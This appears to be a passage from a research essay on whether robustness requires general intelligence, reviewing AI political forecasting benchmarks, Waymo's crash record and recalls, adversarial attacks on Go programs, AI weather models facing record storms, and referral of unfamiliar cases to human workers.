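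The human scores came from a single round in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical method to adjust for the difference in questions, and says this method grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and keep revising. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts. It doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals answer new questions every season and can discuss them.

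A more serious problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's baseline models, which get no news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored about 70.9.

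So nearly all of those baseline models' accuracy on market questions came from the crowd. The best systems search for news and may rely on the price much less. Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the price does not prove that the system copied it. But a system that relied on the market would be robust to political surprises only if the traders were too.

### Political questions on their own

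Most of these scores mix politics with economics, sport, science and other subjects. *FutureEval Spring Results* breaks scores down by the form of the question instead. The bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol, and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions. Many political questions are yes-or-no, so the overall tie may slightly overstate how well the bots do on politics, but the samples are too small to be confident of this.

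An older study, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), reports results by subject. Every model scored better on politics and governance than on economics and finance, with more than 80 questions in each. The political questions may have had more obvious answers, so this does not show that politics is easier to forecast. The study also reports median Brier scores, which do not depend on how bad the worst forecasts are. If five of a hundred possible coups and resignations happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time gets a median score of 0.0025, close to perfect, without having foreseen any of the five.

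"Politics" may also be too broad a category. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), which found that models' forecasting ability depends on what they are asked, divided politics into elections, domestic policy, party ideologies and other subjects.

People and AI systems still disagree on some political questions. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026) reports that in July 568 political scientists gave American democracy an average rating of 60 out of 100. Human forecasters on Metaculus expected the rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while AI systems from Mantic and FutureSearch both predicted 56. The year-end survey will show who was closer, though one question can't settle much. (It is also a performative question, since the political scientists can read the forecasts before they give their next rating.)

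### What produced the gain

Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the bots gained about 19 points on the professionals. Combining many forecasts cannot explain much of this gain. The bot team had ten members in both seasons, and in spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.5, compared with about −2 for teams of two to ten. Adding weaker bots lowered the score. In summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

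More capable general models explain a good part of the improvement between the two seasons. Metaculus runs its own bots with the same instructions and different models, and *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the best of these improve by about 0.9 points a month, or roughly 8 points over the approximately nine months between the seasons. Eight pairs of bots in the spring tournament allow a cleaner comparison, since both bots in a pair used the same model but one reasoned for longer. The bot that reasoned for longer scored higher in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, longer reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3.

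Engineering around the model probably accounts for most of the rest of the gain. In spring 2025 one of Metaculus's plain bots, which do one search and run one set of instructions, came second out of 96. More elaborate bots break a question into parts, run several searches, and check and combine the answers. By late 2025 the five best of these beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points, and the following spring the best plain bot came 18th out of 173. Adding 5 to 11 points to the 8 from better models gives 13 to 19, which is close to the observed gain, but the sum is rough because the estimates come from different comparisons.

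Access to current news improves AI forecasts, but the choice of search service doesn't seem to matter. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. But when Metaculus tested the same model with eleven different search setups, it found no clear winner. Another study in the review found that models' performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years as their training data aged. Retrieving news articles only partly made up for this loss. The study measures distribution shift directly, but it uses questions about past events.

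The leading systems are therefore general language models with extensive engineering around them. The review found that better instructions alone could not make a weaker model match the best ones, and that small models trained specifically for forecasting came close to the leaders but did not match them. This fits the claim that robustness in politics requires general abilities, but a narrow system could not have won these tournaments anyway, because they cover so many subjects. For example, a statistical model that only averages polls might beat every bot on election questions but finish last overall.

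### Upheavals and advice

A season of about a hundred questions that resolve within a few months may include one political upheaval or none. Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved "no", and Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is good on average but likely to fail in a revolution, and an average score would hardly show the failure.

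AI itself has been one such upheaval. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some experts count these misses as a single large error, since all AI abilities tend to rise together. Others think that forecasting from historical rates, which works well in most fields, fails when the rate is changing. If they are right, AI's tie with professional forecasters is not reassuring, because both would fail at the same time.

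Political advice also requires conditional forecasts. A minister wants to know what will happen to crime if the government cuts police budgets, not just whether crime will rise. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before the article, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. If a party tends to win when the economy is already bad, its victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to decisions that intervene, such as giving a drug that produces a normal temperature, rather than to observing that a temperature is normal.

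Nobody can rerun an election with one thing changed, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to measure its effect. They can then compare an AI's causal forecasts with the measured effects. The method should show whether a system can tell causes from coincidences in a world with fixed rules. It will be less informative about real countries, where citizens can read a forecast and react to it.

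## Narrow systems that meet changed conditions

The leading systems in medicine, law and politics are now mostly general language models, so those fields offer few possible counterexamples to claim (a), that robustness within one field requires general intelligence. Systems built for a single job, such as arithmetic, driving, playing Go or forecasting the weather, are better candidates. A counterexample must keep working when conditions change, and its robustness must not come from a general intelligence inside it or behind it.

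### Rules that fit the task

The simplest candidates are programs with the right rule built in. A pocket calculator, for example, uses the same procedure to add every column of digits.

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, and some learn from small problems and then solve larger ones. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe a design called Neural Logic Machines that learned to sort short lists and then sorted longer ones. They also describe a system whose neural and symbolic parts were trained together. It did better than purely neural networks when the numbers to be added got longer and when the Tower of Hanoi got taller. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

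The Tower of Hanoi shows why a rule can work far beyond the examples used to teach it. The rule for moving n disks is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Someone who had memorised only the 7 moves would not know how to solve the puzzle with ten disks, but the same rule solves both. Marcus's digit-copying network similarly needed a rule that applies at every position.

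A system with a correct rule can still fail if its other parts make errors. Suppose a network reads each handwritten digit with 99% accuracy and passes the digits to a perfect adding rule. If its errors are independent, it reads all eight digits of two four-digit numbers correctly 92% of the time, but all hundred digits of two fifty-digit numbers only 37% of the time.

The network may also give the rule's symbols the wrong meaning. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because it must stop for both, the network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still choose the right action throughout training. If engineers then reuse it in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, its rules no longer require it to stop for those pedestrians.

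The systems that sort and add are counterexamples to claim (a), but only for changes that can be described in a few words, such as longer lists or more disks. Nobody has a comparably short rule for how conditions change on a city street.

### Waymo's safety record

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. By November 2026 it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

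Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in its five main cities. The table shows crashes with any reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. The human figures come from police reports in the same cities. Waymo adjusted them for the districts where its cars drive most and, for injury crashes, added an estimate of unreported ones.

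An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the same conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers. The results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

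The differences between cities are the most useful part of Waymo's table for judging robustness. Waymo's injury rate in its worst city is about 1.7 times the rate in its best, while the human rate varies more than threefold. The cars therefore did about as well in Austin and Atlanta, which Waymo entered late, as in the cities where it started.

But Waymo prepares for each move. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company begins by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers. The figures measure how well the cars drive after that work, much as the updated sepsis alarm's results came from hospitals that had first retrained it. The figures also don't cover some changes in conditions. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's warning that it hardly ever snows in these cities, and the figures for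 human drivers leave out freeways.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also objects in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such totals can work as publicity and play down edge cases, the rare situations that a system handles badly. The totals are still good evidence about ordinary driving, but they provide little evidence about a scene that a car meets once in a million miles.

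### Floods, school buses and closed lanes

Most of Waymo's documented failures involve rare scenes that ordinary drivers usually understand at once. In May 2025, according to Semafor, it recalled more than 1,200 cars after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. These recalls are mostly software updates that Waymo sends to its own cars. That December it recalled about 3,000 because cars had driven past school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms. In April 2026 it recalled 3,791 after a car entered a flooded road in San Antonio. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the cars could slow down for standing water on a faster road but still drive into it.

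Freeways are the most instructive case because Waymo knew they would be different. When it opened its freeway service in November 2025, its executives told reporters that freeways had their own edge cases, including construction and police activity (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Both caused trouble within a year.

In April 2026 Waymo's self-driving cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo told the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo updated the software to correct both faults and returned to freeways on 25 June.

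The repair did not last. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November a car also tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it. California barred the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. At the end of the month it issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for the closed-lane problem, for which Waymo had no remedy yet except staying off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

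None of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. A car can evidently misjudge where it is and still avoid hitting anything, which helps explain why Waymo's crash record is so good even though its cars sometimes behave very poorly in unusual scenes.

### What the cars rely on

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the parts that keep the cars working when conditions vary. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes with laser light, and radar tracks speeds and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. A change that stops one sensor from working may not affect the others. Detailed maps record what each street normally looks like, so the onboard computer can focus on what is new.

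Waymo also rehearses rare events in simulation, such as a car suddenly cutting across three lanes. The other cars in these simulations react to what the Waymo car does, which traffic in a replayed recording would not. Finally, a separate layer of software checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks them.

Some of Waymo's rivals, including Tesla and Wayve, are instead developing "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried such systems and they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its rivals cannot easily copy 15 years of engineering. Axios considers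 the question open.

The checking layer is an example of what Marra and colleagues call a shield. They warn that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. Software that checks a path against traffic law can keep a car out of a closed lane only if another part of the system has detected the closure.

All these parts are examples of careful engineering, built-in structure or carefully chosen training data, so they count against claim (a). Waymo also has two sources of robustness that don't count against it.

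One is a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, trained with Google's general model Gemini. It gives the driving system hints about scenes "far outside its standard training data". Waymo's example is a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. The model is too slow to steer and judges space poorly, so faster networks do the driving. Waymo gives no figures for how the cars would perform without the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their robustness depends on it. The November recall over hand signals suggests that the model did not make the cars dependable even on Waymo's own example, although the fault may have been in how the rest of the system used its hints.

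The other source is people, since a car that is unsure can send a question to a remote worker and accept or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). With only one worker for about every 43 cars, the cars must handle nearly everything themselves. But the scenes they ask about are likely to be the unfamiliar ones, which are the ones that matter for claim (a).

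### Brooks on driving and general intelligence

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that anything with general human-level intelligence should be able to drive, because people can, though a self-driving car does not need such intelligence. He therefore considered driving a lower bound on general intelligence, and a very low one. If leading engineers expected cars that could drive anywhere to take another 30 to 50 years, he reasoned, human-level AI must be at least as far away.

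A reader objected that fully autonomous cars would need almost complete general intelligence. Brooks replied that he was not so sure, but said he might be too optimistic. He expected self-driving cars to arrive first in limited areas, partly because cities would change their roads to suit the cars.

Engineers make a similar distinction between "Level 4" cars, which drive without supervision under certain conditions, and "Level 5" cars, which would do so under all conditions. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and IIHS notes that no Level 5 car exists yet. Claim (a) looks weak for Level 4 driving, because a system made mostly of narrow parts has coped with the ordinary variety of traffic in several mapped cities. Waymo's record offers little evidence against the claim for Level 5 driving, because when the cars have handled a condition badly, the company has tended to narrow the conditions under which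 they drive.

### Go programs and the ring of stones

Go should suit a narrow system far better than driving does, because the rules never change and the whole board is always visible. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

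The attacker does not play Go well. In Go, a player captures stones by completely surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The same method worked against other leading programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a good amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

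Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The first was a version of KataGo whose developers had added ring positions to its training. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against a series of attackers, each designed to beat its latest version. For the third, they trained a new program with a different kind of network. Some of the defenses stopped the known attacks, but new attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

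As with Waymo and closed lanes, training on examples of a failure had fixed those cases but not the general weakness. Road works come up in ordinary driving, whereas a ring of stones is so unusual in normal play that KataGo's weakness did not affect its results until someone searched for it. Go programs therefore perform superbly on average and terribly in the worst case, even though Go is a small, closed domain.

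This counts against the idea that narrow skill becomes robust by itself if taken far enough. It is weaker evidence that the problem is a lack of general intelligence, because KataGo is missing a small piece of knowledge about Go, a dependable way to judge whether a ring of stones is in danger. General language models have the same kind of weakness, since people keep finding prompts that get around their safety training.

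### Storms stronger than any on record

A weather model may have to forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast from past weather, on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. For other versions, they removed those storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

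All versions forecast everyday global weather about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference between them. But the version trained without any strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, and predicted much weaker ones. The versions trained without strong storms in only one ocean had some skill at forecasting them there, so some of what they learned from storms elsewhere had carried over. CLIP models showed a similar pattern with sketches.

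Traditional forecasting programs are just as narrow as FourCastNet, but they calculate the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. These equations hold for a storm of any strength, while FourCastNet has no rule that remains valid outside its data. The traditional programs can therefore forecast storms stronger than any on record without having general intelligence. They still make errors, because they divide the atmosphere into coarse blocks and approximate what happens inside each one.

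FourCastNet dates from 2022, and there are now better AI weather models. Sun and colleagues expect their result to apply to the newer models because these learn in much the same way, but they tested only one model and one type of extreme weather.

### Recognising unfamiliar cases and handing them over

A narrow system can detect input that looks unfamiliar and pass it to a person. Two numbers describe how well this works. Coverage is the fraction of cases that the system decides itself, and the error rate is the fraction of those decisions that are wrong.

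Suppose a program reads handwritten postcodes on 10,000 envelopes, of which 9,000 are ordinary and 1,000 are in an unfamiliar style. It misreads 1% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, so it makes 90 + 600 = 690 errors, an error rate of 6.9%. Its developers then add a detector that sends 90% of the unfamiliar envelopes to a clerk, along with 10% of the ordinary ones by mistake. The program now reads only 8,100 ordinary envelopes and 100 unfamiliar ones, or 82% of the total. It makes 81 + 60 = 141 errors on these 8,200, an error rate of 1.7%.

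The program is now much more reliable but no more competent. It would still misread 60% of the unfamiliar envelopes if it had to read them, and it relies on the clerk's ability to do so. A program that passed every envelope to the clerk would make no errors but would be useless, so the error rate means little without the share of envelopes passed on, and vice versa.

The benefit also depends on the mix of cases and on the detector. The last two rows of the table each change only one of these.

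| | Share accepted | Error among accepted | Envelopes for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100% | 6.9% | 0 |
| Detector, 10% of envelopes unfamiliar | 82% | 1.7% | 1,800 |
| Detector, 50% of envelopes unfamiliar | 50% | 6.9% | 5,000 |
| Detector can't tell a new style from ordinary writing, 10% unfamiliar | 90% | 6.9% | 1,000 |

In the third row, half of the envelopes are unfamiliar. The detector works as well as before, but it now accepts 500 unfamiliar envelopes, and the error rate is back to what it was without a detector. The clerk also has almost three times as much work.

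In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disrupted Waymo's robotaxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to a Waymo explanation quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that a backlog built up and answers came late. Some stationary robotaxis blocked others. Referring unfamiliar cases to remote workers works best when the cases arrive separately, but a distribution shift tends to produce many at once.

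In the last row of the table, the detector fails. It treats a new style of handwriting as ordinary, so it passes on only 10% of those envelopes. The share accepted rises from 82% to 90%, which looks like an improvement on its own, but the error rate quadruples. The cars that drove past the closure signs in Phoenix failed in the same way, because they did not recognise the construction zone and so nothing triggered a request for help. Concept shift, as with the banned non-compete clauses, is even harder to catch for a detector that checks only the input, because the input may not change.

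A car that correctly stops and asks a person for help can do worse than if it had not asked, because the person may give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary finding that the worker replied "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo and its competitors had all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office said this incident put that claim in doubt.
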